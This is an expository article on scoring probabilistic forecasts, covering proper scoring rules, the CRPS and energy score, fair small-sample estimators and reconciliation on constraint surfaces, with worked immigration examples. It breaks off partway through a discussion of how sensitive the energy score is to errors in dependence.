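# Relative CRPS and energy score for comparing probabilistic forecasts, and when Euclidean-distance scores mislead on constrained spaces

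## Forecast distributions, scoring rules and constraints

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the energy score are formulas for grading probabilistic forecasts, which spread probability over the possible outcomes. The CRPS applies to forecasts of a single numerical quantity. The energy score extends it to several quantities forecast jointly, using the distances between points. Lower is better for both. Researchers often report the relative CRPS or relative energy score, which is a method's average score divided by the average score of an original "base" forecast. A ratio below 1 means the method did better than the base.

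These scores become harder to interpret when equations link the quantities, as when a national total equals the sum of its regions or a rate equals one count divided by another. If such an equation is nonlinear, the possible outcomes lie on a curved surface, while the energy score measures straight-line distance. It is then easy to confuse whether a score still gives its best value to the true distribution with whether it ranks flawed forecasts by the losses they would cause.

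### Forecast distributions

A point forecast is a single number, such as 10,000 immigrants next year. A forecast distribution gives probabilities across the whole range of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of between 9,000 and 11,000 immigrants and a 5% chance of more than 14,000. An official planning housing for the arrivals needs to know about that 5% chance as much as the middle of the range. For continuous quantities, the forecast takes the form of a density or a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

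Many forecasting methods give no formula for this function and instead produce a sample forecast, also called an ensemble, which is a finite set of simulated values that represents the distribution. If 150 out of 1,000 simulated values exceed 12,000, the forecast probability of exceeding 12,000 is 15%. Weather services rely on ensembles, which had become the preferred operational tool for probabilistic weather forecasts by 2004, according to *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004). When the forecast covers several quantities, each member of the sample is a complete scenario with one value for every quantity, so the sample also shows which quantities tend to rise and fall together.

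### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast distribution and the observed outcome into one number, here a penalty. The expected score of a forecast is its average penalty if outcomes are drawn repeatedly from a given distribution. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution always has the lowest expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution ties with it. Squared error between the forecast's mean and the outcome is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the correct mean ties with the true one, even if its spread is wrong.

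A yes/no event shows why the scoring formula matters. Suppose a forecaster knows that immigration has a 0.7 chance of rising next year. Let p be the probability the forecaster states, and let y be 1 if immigration rises and 0 if it does not. The squared error is (p − y)², and the absolute error is |p − y|. If the forecaster states 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21.

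| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of being wrong minimizes the expected error by claiming certainty. For a forecast p and any true chance q, expected squared error equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the minimum is at p = q. Expected absolute error equals q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1 unless q is exactly one half.

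The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes/no event. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1950 paper in which Brier looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. McCarthy first stated the general condition for such rules clearly in 1956.

A single outcome is little evidence of which forecaster is better. If immigration falls, a forecaster who stated 0.2 scores 0.04 and the honest one scores 0.49. Evaluators therefore average the scores over many forecasts and outcomes and prefer the method with the lower average.

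A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but two proper rules can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. For example, an event has a true chance of 0.10, and one forecaster gives it 0.01 while another gives it 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are 0.098 and 0.113, so the forecast of 0.01 ranks better. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its expected values are 0.47 for the forecast of 0.01 and 0.40 for the forecast of 0.25, so the order is reversed. This happens because the logarithmic score gives a much larger penalty when an event occurs that the forecaster considered almost impossible. A forecast of 0.10 has a better expected score than either under both rules.

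Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the use of the forecast. Practically every real forecast is imperfect, so this choice matters in almost every comparison.

A forecasting method is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. Its sharpness is how concentrated its distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated but nearly useless. A forecaster who can identify half the days as having a 60% chance of rain and the other half as having none is also calibrated but much sharper, with an expected Brier score of 0.12 compared with 0.21 for the first. Gneiting and colleagues described the aim as maximizing sharpness subject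 to calibration, and Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) note in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that proper scoring rules assess both properties at once.

### Constraints, coherence and reconciliation

*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) uses Swiss data on annual immigrants, the foreign population, and the immigration rate, which is immigrants divided by foreign population. This equation holds for the country and for each of its 26 cantons. The cantons' immigrants and foreign populations must also add up to their respective national totals.

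Suppose separate models forecast 10 thousand immigrants, a foreign population of 50 thousand and an immigration rate of 0.25 for one canton. Each number may look reasonable alone, but they cannot all be right, because 10/50 gives a rate of 0.20. An official who multiplies the forecast rate by the forecast population will plan for 12.5 thousand immigrants, a quarter more than the direct forecast.

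Forecasts of this kind are called base forecasts and are usually made separately for each series. A forecast is coherent if it obeys the constraints that link the quantities, and incoherent otherwise. A forecast distribution is coherent if all of its probability lies on combinations of values that obey the constraints.

Sensible forecasting practice normally produces incoherent forecasts. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) forecasts US death rates with the Lee–Carter model, a standard mortality model, and death counts and populations with general-purpose time-series models. Each method suited its series, but nothing in the procedure forced the forecast death rate to equal forecast deaths divided by forecast population.

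Reconciliation adjusts base forecasts so that they become coherent, but the constraint alone does not determine the result. The canton's forecasts could become (10, 50, 0.20), (12.5, 50, 0.25) or (10, 40, 0.25), depending on which number is changed, and all three are coherent. In *Coherence is not enough*, Hu and Kang (2026) apply six interpretations of the instruction to reconcile two stores' demand forecasts to a required total of 85. The first store's share ranges from 27.5 to 51.1.

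A common way to choose is projection, which moves the forecast to the nearest coherent point. For the canton, with the counts in thousands, the nearest coherent point by Euclidean distance is almost exactly (10, 50, 0.20). Nearly the whole adjustment falls on the rate because, in these units, a change of 0.05 in the rate is tiny compared with a change of one or two thousand people. The adjustment would be the same however reliable each forecast was. Forecasters therefore often rescale each quantity by the typical size of its forecast errors before projecting.

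Projection also works for sample forecasts. Biswas and colleagues draw scenarios from the base forecast distribution, move each one to its nearest coherent point, and use the results as the reconciled distribution. They also test conditioning, which restricts the base distribution to the coherent points and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to one.

Conditioning on a nonlinear constraint requires the forecaster to choose how to measure the mismatch between rate and counts. An exact match has probability zero in a continuous distribution, so the forecaster accepts near matches and then shrinks the tolerance. Hu and Kang show, for the similar case of an unemployment rate, that the result depends on the measure chosen. For immigration, a fixed tolerance in the rate permits a larger mismatch in people where the population is larger. Compared with a fixed tolerance in people, it gives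 a scenario with a population of 60 thousand one and a half times the relative weight of a scenario with 40 thousand. Both procedures yield coherent distributions, but different ones. This reweighting does not arise with a linear constraint such as a total, written in its usual form.

### Flat and curved constraint surfaces

The constraint surface is the set of all coherent points. If the numbers of immigrants in two cantons must add up to a total, we can treat the two counts and the total as coordinates in three-dimensional space, where the coherent points form a plane. The average of any two coherent points is then also coherent. For example, (10, 20, 30) and (20, 40, 60) average to (15, 30, 45), and 15 + 30 = 45.

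 In plain figures, 15 + 30 = 45.

When one variable is the ratio of two others, a sample forecast can consist entirely of coherent scenarios and still have an incoherent mean. Hu and Kang give an example with two equally likely scenarios for the number of unemployed, the labor force and the unemployment rate, (10, 100, 0.1) and (40, 200, 0.2). Both are coherent, but their average is (25, 150, 0.15), and 25/150 is about 0.167. The straight line between the two scenarios leaves the surface of coherent points, so that surface is curved. The mismatch occurs because the rate and the labor force rise together. The average number of unemployed, 25, equals the average rate times the average labor force (22.5) plus the covariance of the two (2.5). The same arithmetic applies to immigrants, foreign population and immigration rate.

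Taking logarithms would make a single ratio constraint linear, because the logarithm of the rate is the difference between the logarithms of the two counts. Girolimetto and colleagues explain why this doesn't work in a full system. The requirement that regional counts add up to a national count becomes nonlinear in the logarithms, so the curvature moves from the ratio to the sum. They call the curved surface defined by the constraints the coherent manifold. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension.

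### Euclidean and geodesic distance

Euclidean distance is measured in a straight line, which may cross space that the forecast quantities cannot occupy. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the constraint surface or network. For example, two towns on opposite shores of a lake may be 3 kilometers apart in a straight line and 20 kilometers apart by road. If a forecast places a road accident in one town and it happens in the other, the Euclidean error is 3 kilometers, but an ambulance waiting in the first town has to drive 20. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, suggest that geodesic distance may be the more meaningful measure of error for some forecasting tasks.

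On a flat plane, the geodesic and Euclidean distances are equal because the straight line between two points stays in the plane. On a curved surface, the geodesic distance is at least as long, and the gap depends on the curvature, the distance between the points and the units. Between the scenarios (10, 100, 0.1) and (40, 200, 0.2), the gap is less than one part in a million. If the forecaster expresses the rate per thousand people, so 0.1 and 0.2 become 100 and 200, the geodesic distance is still at most about 2% longer than the Euclidean distance.

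## How the CRPS scores a forecast of one quantity

The CRPS compares a forecast distribution for a single quantity with one observed value. The possible outcomes lie on a number line, so the distance between two values is their absolute difference. The score can be written equivalently as a squared gap between two cumulative distributions, a difference between two average distances, or an average loss over quantiles.

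### The squared gap between cumulative distributions

A forecast distribution for immigration implies a probability for every yes/no question of the form "Will immigration be at or below x?" The Brier score can grade any one of these probabilities. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, wanted a payoff that would lead a person to state an entire distribution honestly. An experimenter could choose one threshold x and grade only that probability, but the payoff would then depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. Their solution was to add up the payoffs over all thresholds. With the Brier score and equal weight on every threshold, this gives the CRPS:

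CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at or above the observed outcome y and 0 otherwise. This step function is the cumulative distribution of a perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on y. The CRPS is therefore the area under the squared difference between the actual forecast's cumulative distribution and that of a perfect forecast.

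Take a sample forecast of 1, 2 and 4 and an outcome of 3. The two curves differ only between 1 and 4.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability of a value at or below | Perfect forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 3 to 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 |

Each row covers an interval of length 1, so the CRPS is 6/9, or 0.667.

Matheson and Winkler noted that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different route. Their journal article, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, appeared in 1976. The score is named after the ranked probability score, which Epstein proposed in 1969 for ordered categories such as low, medium and high. The continuous version replaces the sum over categories with an integral over thresholds (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008, *On the effect of ensemble size*). According to Waghmare and Ziegel,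 the CRPS is now the most popular scoring rule for numerical quantities in meteorology.

The CRPS is appealing partly because it improves as a forecast places probability closer to the outcome. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so a forecaster gets no credit for placing high probability just beside it.

### Expected distances

The distance form of the CRPS is

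CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E means the average and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. Without the second term, a forecaster would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median, however uncertain the future was.

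This equals the squared gap because the distance between two values is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. For example, the values 1 and 4 are 3 apart, and every threshold between them has one value on each side. The average distance between two random values is therefore the probability that a threshold separates them, added up over all thresholds.

At a given threshold x, let p be the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and let o be 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 if it is above. The threshold separates a draw X from the outcome with probability p(1 − o) + (1 − p)o, which equals p + o − 2po. It separates two independent draws with probability 2p(1 − p), and half of that is p − p². Subtracting gives

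(p + o − 2po) − (p − p²) = p² − 2po + o = (p − o)²

The last step uses o² = o, which holds because o is 0 or 1. The result is the squared gap at that threshold, and integrating it over all thresholds gives the CRPS. The forecast needs a finite mean, because otherwise both average distances are infinite.

The sample 1, 2, 4 with outcome 3 gives the same score this way. The distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/3. There are nine ordered pairs of sample values, including each value paired with itself, and their distances add up to 12, so they also average 4/3. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 4/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.667.

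If the forecast is a single number, two draws are always equal and the spread term is zero, so the CRPS becomes the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that single-number forecasts can therefore be compared directly with full distributions. In the example, a forecast of only the middle value, 2, would score 1, compared with 0.667 for the whole sample.

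If the outcome y can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS becomes the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability that y = 1. Between 0 and 1, the forecast's cumulative distribution is 1 − p. The perfect forecast's cumulative distribution is 0 there if y = 1 and 1 if y = 0, so the squared gap is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second.

### Average quantile loss

Under the forecast, the quantity has probability α of being at or below its α-quantile. Suppose an official prepares beds for q immigrants and y arrive. Each missing bed adds α to the loss and each empty bed adds 1 − α. The total, called the quantile loss or pinball loss, is α(y − q) if y is at least q and (1 − α)(q − y) otherwise. Preparing for the α-quantile minimizes the expected loss. At α = 0.9, a missing bed adds nine times as much loss as an empty one, and the best choice is the number that arrivals have a 90% chance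 of not exceeding.

The CRPS is twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. This follows from swapping the order of integration over thresholds and levels. At a threshold x below the outcome, the squared gap is F(x)², which is the integral of 2α over levels α from 0 to F(x). Each level α whose quantile is below the outcome thus contributes 2α at every threshold between the two, which adds up to 2α times the distance between them. By the same argument, a level whose quantile is above the outcome contributes 2(1 − α) times the distance.

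For a sample, the average needs only one quantile level per value. The values 1, 2 and 4 are the quantiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. With an outcome of 3, their losses are 2/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which average 1/3. Doubling this gives 0.667 again.

Matheson and Winkler built one family of scoring rules from yes/no questions about thresholds and another from quantile losses. The two families differ in general, but they rank forecasts identically when the first uses the Brier score and both use equal weights, although Matheson and Winkler described them as completely different. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits Laio and Tamea with rewriting the CRPS in quantile form in 2007.

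The quantile form is convenient when a method produces quantiles directly. *CRPS Learning* (2021) approximates the score by averaging the loss over evenly spaced levels, such as all the percentiles. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses the area form for ensembles and the quantile form for quantile forecasts.

### Normal forecasts

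For some distributions there is an exact formula. Gneiting and Raftery noted that a lack of such formulas had held back the use of the CRPS, and derived one for normal distributions from the distance form. If the forecast has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (y − μ)/σ, then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose two forecasters both center their forecasts on 10 thousand immigrants. One gives a standard deviation of 1 thousand and the other gives 3 thousand.

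| Outcome (thousands) | CRPS, standard deviation 1 | CRPS, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| 14 | 3.44 | 2.56 |

The sharp forecast scores better than the wide one only when the outcome is within about 1.5 thousand of the center. Neither score is zero even when the outcome is exactly at the center, because both forecasters gave probability to other values.

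### Strict propriety

The expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), applies at every threshold x, with the forecast probability F(x) as p and the true chance G(x) as q. Here G is the cumulative distribution that outcomes actually follow. Adding up over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS, a decomposition that Machete (2011) writes out in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*:

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

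The second integral is the expected score of the true distribution, which the forecaster cannot influence. The first integral is the excess score from a wrong forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only if F and G are equal at every threshold, because two cumulative distributions that differ anywhere differ over some interval, which makes the integral positive. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper.

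This requires outcomes with a finite mean. Otherwise the second integral is infinite, and every forecast has the same infinite expected score. Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is proper for all distributions and strictly proper for those with a finite mean.

If immigration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 thousand, forecasting that distribution gives an expected CRPS of 0.564 thousand. The best single-number forecast, the center of the distribution, gives 0.798 thousand. A normal forecast with the right center but a standard deviation of 3 thousand gives 0.831 thousand, so greatly overstating the uncertainty is slightly worse than ignoring it.

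The excess score is the same if we swap the forecast and the truth. A forecast with a standard deviation of 3 when the true one is 1 has an excess of 0.266, and so does a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 when the true one is 3. A forecaster who shifts the whole true distribution up by 1 thousand also gets the same expected score as one who shifts it down by 1 thousand, even though an official may consider a housing shortage much worse than a surplus.

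### Estimation from a finite sample

With M simulated values x₁, …, x_M, the simplest method is to treat the sample as the forecast distribution, with probability 1/M on each value. This gives the plug-in formula, which produced the 0.667 above:

average of |xᵢ − y| − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2M²)

If the sample is drawn at random from the forecast distribution, this formula overstates that distribution's score on average. M of the M² pairs match a value with itself and have a distance of zero, so the average distance between pairs is, on average, only (M − 1)/M times its true value, and the formula subtracts too little for spread. Ferro and colleagues show that the expected excess is E|X − X′|/(2M), which shrinks as the sample grows.

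The fair version of the formula divides by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², so the average no longer counts pairs of a value with itself. In the example, the six remaining pairs have an average distance of 2, so the score is 4/3 − 1 = 0.333, half the plug-in score. The gap is large because the sample has only three values. With 1,000 values, the correction is usually negligible.

The bias makes comparisons between samples of different sizes unreliable. Suppose immigration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 thousand. One method draws 10 values from exactly this distribution, and another draws 1,000 values from a distribution that is 50% too wide. These are the expected scores:

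| Forecast distribution | Sample size | Plug-in CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (standard deviation 1) | 10 | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| Correct (standard deviation 1) | 1,000 | 0.565 | 0.564 |
| Too wide (standard deviation 1.5) | 1,000 | 0.593 | 0.592 |

The plug-in formula ranks the wrong distribution above the correct one only because the wrong one has the larger sample. The fair formula ranks them correctly. Ferro and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the score a method would have at another sample size, so an evaluator can compare a 10-member ensemble with a 50-member one as if both had 50 members.

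Equal sample sizes don't remove the problem entirely, because the plug-in formula favors forecasts that are too narrow. Ferro (2014) calculated in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that if outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the spread with the best expected plug-in score is 0.38 for samples of two, 0.63 for samples of four and 0.79 for samples of eight. A scoring rule for samples is fair if its expected score, averaged over both the outcomes and the random draws, is best when the draws come from the true distribution.

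This matters most when a forecaster uses the score to train a model. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce ensembles of hourly weather forecasts for stations in the French Alps. Computer memory limited how many members the model could generate at each training step, so they used the fair versions of the CRPS and the energy score.

The effect of the correction can be modest in ordinary evaluations. Ferro found that it lowered the CRPS of two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts from 51 to 49 and from 42 to 39 millimeters per month. Their ranking stayed the same, and the changes were small compared with the standard errors of 6.5 to 8.8.

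The plug-in formula is still right in some cases. The scoringrules software package uses it by default because, according to its documentation, people who make decisions generally have only the sample, not the distribution behind it. It also suits forecasters who deliberately choose their M values as quantiles. The plug-in score is twice the average quantile loss at the levels 1/(2M), 3/(2M) and so on, so the best choice is the true quantiles at these levels. For two values, these are the 25% and 75% quantiles.

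The fair formula assumes independent draws, and Ferro shows that no single formula is fair for every kind of dependence between draws. Reconciliation that applies the same fixed projection to each draw separately keeps independent draws independent, so the formula remains valid.

A single fair score is also hard to interpret. If the sample is 1, 2, 4 and the outcome is 2, the fair score is zero, the same as for a perfect forecast, even though the sample values range from 1 to 4.

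### Units, tails and single series

The CRPS has the same units as the series. A score of 0.6 for immigrants in thousands means 600 people, and a score of 0.01 for the immigration rate is a difference in a ratio, so adding the two is meaningless. Even among series with the same units, large cantons dominate a simple average because their errors are larger. Dividing by a base forecast's score removes the units. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) instead proposes a version of the CRPS that does not depend on scale.

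Changing the unit from thousands of people to single people multiplies every score by 1,000 and leaves the ranking of methods for that series unchanged. A nonlinear change, such as taking logarithms, can reverse the ranking. If 10 thousand immigrants arrive, a single-number forecast of 5 thousand has an error of 5 thousand and one of 16 thousand has an error of 6 thousand, so the lower forecast scores better. In natural logarithms the errors are 0.69 and 0.47, so the higher forecast scores better. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that the logarithmic score ranks forecasts the same way after smooth transformations and lists this among the reasons for always reporting it.

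The CRPS also gives little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose immigration is normally about 10 thousand, with a standard deviation of 1 thousand, but has a 1% chance of surging to about 20 thousand. If a forecaster leaves out the surge, the forecast's cumulative probability is too high by about 0.01 at thresholds between 10 and 20 thousand. Squaring that gap gives 0.0001, which adds only about one person to the expected CRPS over this range. A forecaster who includes the surge but centers the rest of the distribution 100 people too high has an expected CRPS nearly three people worse than that of the true distribution. For an official planning emergency housing, missing the surge is a much more serious error.

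Du gives an example in which this affects the ranking of two forecasts. Outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and one forecast's standard deviation is too large by the same factor that the other's is too small. The narrow forecast always gets the better expected CRPS, and the wide forecast gets the better expected logarithmic score. With a factor of 2, the expected CRPS is 0.610 for the narrow forecast and 0.656 for the wide one. The true probability of an outcome more than two true standard deviations above the center is 2.3%, but the narrow forecast puts it at 0.003% and the wide forecast at 16%. Du notes that the example does not mean the CRPS favors narrow forecasts in general.

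Du's strongest criticism is that the CRPS of any given forecast is best when the outcome falls at the median, however little probability the forecaster placed there. Suppose a referendum will lead to either 5 thousand or 15 thousand immigrants, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. If 10 thousand arrive, which the forecaster considered impossible, the CRPS is 2.5 thousand, the same as if 5 or 15 thousand had arrived. This is consistent with strict propriety, which concerns expected scores, but it means that a good CRPS on one occasion doesn't show that the forecaster considered the outcome likely.

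The logarithmic score also has a drawback, since it needs a density. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of rainfall, which has a positive probability of being exactly zero. Forecasts given as samples have no density either, unless the evaluator estimates one.

When the tails matter, the evaluator can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap at each threshold by a weight before integrating. Matheson and Winkler suggested giving more weight to regions of particular interest. An evaluator who cares only about values above t can raise every forecast value and outcome below t to t and then compute the ordinary CRPS, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* describes. Forecasts that differ only below t get the same score, so this version is proper but not strictly proper.

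The CRPS scores one series at a time. An evaluator can average it over many series, but the average doesn't depend on whether the forecaster has correctly described which series rise and fall together.

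## How the energy score scores several quantities together

The energy score takes the distance form of the CRPS and replaces the absolute difference between two numbers with the Euclidean distance between two points. Each point holds one value for every quantity, so the score depends on how the quantities move together as well as on each one separately. Gneiting and Raftery define it, with the sign changed so that lower is better, as

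ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

The symbols mean the same as in the CRPS formula, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The exponent β can be any number strictly between 0 and 2. Evaluators almost always choose 1, and β is 1 below unless stated otherwise. With β = 1 and a single quantity, the energy score is the CRPS.

The average of ‖X‖^β under the forecast must be finite. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeat the advice to choose a small β for heavy-tailed data, because a small β can keep this average finite.

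### The distance term and the spread term

As in the CRPS, the score subtracts a spread term, ½ E‖X − X′‖, from a distance term, E‖X − y‖.

For a sample of M scenarios x₁, …, x_M, the plug-in formula is

average of ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all ordered pairs) / (2M²)

Suppose a forecaster gives three scenarios for immigration to two cantons, in thousands: (10, 20), (13, 20) and (13, 24). The outcome is (10, 24). The distances from the scenarios to the outcome are 4, 5 and 3, which average 4. The distances between the scenarios are 3, 4 and 5. Each counts twice among the ordered pairs, so they sum to 24, and the spread term is 24/(2 × 3²) ≈ 1.33. The energy score is the average distance to the outcome minus the spread term, or about 4 − 1.33 = 2.67 thousand people.

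This formula has the same small-sample bias as the plug-in CRPS, and the same fair correction removes it. In the example, the fair score is 4 − 2 = 2.

Computing the distance between every pair of scenarios is slow for large samples, since 1,000 scenarios form 499,500 distinct pairs. Ziel and Berk suggest pairing each scenario only with the next one in the list. If the scenarios are drawn independently, this estimates the average distance without bias but with more noise.

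### What the CRPS misses

Suppose immigration to two cantons will be either 1 thousand above its usual level in both or 1 thousand below in both, with equal chance, so the outcome is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). One forecaster predicts exactly this distribution. Another treats the cantons as independent and gives each of the four combinations of 1 and −1 a 25% chance. A third expects the cantons to move in opposite directions and gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1) a 50% chance each.

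| Forecast | CRPS for each canton | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Together (the truth) | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.854 |
| Opposite | 0.5 | 1.293 |

All three forecasters give each canton a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of −1, so their CRPS values are identical. Their energy scores differ because they depend on distances between whole scenarios. If the outcome is (1, 1), the true forecast has one scenario at distance 0 and one at distance 2√2, for an average of 1.414. Both scenarios of the opposite forecast are at distance 2. Subtracting the spread term, which is 0.707 for both forecasts, gives energy scores of 0.707 for the true forecast and 1.293 for the opposite one.

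This difference would matter to an official who keeps a shared reserve of beds for the two cantons. The combined number of immigrants will be 2 thousand above or below its usual level, but the opposite forecast implies that it will stay at its usual level.

### Strict propriety and the energy distance

The strict propriety of the energy score follows from that of the CRPS. When an arrow in the plane is projected perpendicularly onto a line, the length of the projection depends on the line's direction, but its average over all directions is always 2/π, or about 64%, of the arrow's length. In higher dimensions the fraction is smaller but still the same for every arrow. The distance between two points is therefore a constant c times the average, over all directions, of the absolute difference between their projections.

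Applying this to both terms shows that the energy score is c times the CRPS of the projected forecast, averaged over all directions. Each projection is a weighted combination of the quantities. For two cantons, the projections include each canton alone and, up to a constant factor, their total and their difference.

Let Y and Y′ be independent draws from the true distribution G. The expected score of the true distribution is ½ E‖Y − Y′‖. Subtracting it from the expected score of a forecast F gives the excess score:

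E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖ = c × average over directions θ of ∫ (F_θ(t) − G_θ(t))² dt

F_θ and G_θ are the cumulative distribution functions of F and G projected onto direction θ. Ziel and Berk call the left-hand side the energy distance between F and G, while others double it or take a square root. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the projections of F and G have the same distribution in every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, F and G are then identical. The energy score is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

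In the example, the three forecasts differ when projected onto the total but not when projected onto either canton. An error only in the dependence between quantities always has this form, because it leaves the projections onto single quantities correct and changes only projections onto combinations of them.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for every exponent between 0 and 2. One proof uses the characteristic function φ_X(z) = E exp(i z·X), which determines a distribution completely. For d quantities and these exponents, ‖u‖^β is proportional to the integral of (1 − cos(z·u))/‖z‖^(d+β) over all z. The average of 1 − cos(z·(X − Y)) is 1 minus the real part of φ_X(z) times the complex conjugate of φ_Y(z). For two draws from the same forecast it is 1 − |φ_X(z)|². Combining the three terms of the energy distance leaves ½|φ_X(z) − φ_Y(z)|² at each z, so

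energy distance is proportional to ∫ |φ_X(z) − φ_Y(z)|² / ‖z‖^(d+β) dz

This is again zero only if the two distributions are the same.

### The negative-type condition

An evaluator can build a similar score from another distance g by using E g(X, y) − ½ E g(X, X′). This score is proper if g meets the negative-type condition. In words, the average distance between a point from one group and a point from another must be at least the mean of the average distances within the two groups, counting the zero distance from each point to itself. As a formula, for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to zero,

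sum over all i and j of aᵢ aⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0

Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of point xᵢ and qᵢ its true probability. The differences aᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero, and inserting them into the sum gives E g(X, X′) + E g(Y, Y′) − 2 E g(X, Y), which is minus twice the excess score. The condition therefore means that no forecast has a better expected score than the truth, so the score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery also note that if g fails the condition, some wrong forecast has a better expected score than the truth.

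The condition guarantees propriety but not strict propriety. City-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, meets the condition. But the resulting score is the sum of the CRPS values, so the three forecasts for the two cantons would tie. The largest difference in any coordinate is also a distance, but it fails the condition when there are three or more quantities. Distances measured along a curved surface need a separate check.

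### Why the exponent must be below 2

Suppose a quantity is certain to be 0, and a forecaster gives −1 and 1 a 50% chance each. The distance term is 1 for every exponent β. Two independent draws differ by 2 half the time, so the spread term is 2^β/4. This forecast scores 1 − 2^β/4, and the true forecast scores 0.

| Exponent β | Score of the wrong forecast | Score of the true forecast |
|---|---|---|
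| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

With an exponent of 2 the wrong forecast ties with the truth, and with an exponent of 3 it wins.

As with the squared error for a single quantity, when the exponent is 2, every forecast with the correct mean has the same expected score as the true distribution, whatever its spread or dependence. Let μ be the forecast's mean and V the sum of the variances of all the quantities. Then E‖X − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + V, and E‖X − X′‖² = 2V. The score subtracts half of the second expectation from the first, so V cancels and leaves ‖μ − y‖², the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome.

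### The dispute over sensitivity to dependence

Strict propriety guarantees that getting the dependence between quantities wrong raises the expected score, but it doesn't determine the size of the increase. Researchers disagree about whether the increase is large enough to be useful.

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, measured the percentage by which a wrong forecast's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution when both are normal. Suppose immigration to two cantons always moves exactly together, with a standard deviation of 1 thousand in each. A forecaster gets each canton's distribution right but treats the two as independent. This forecaster's expected energy score is 0.857 thousand, only 7.4% worse than the 0.798 thousand for the true distribution.

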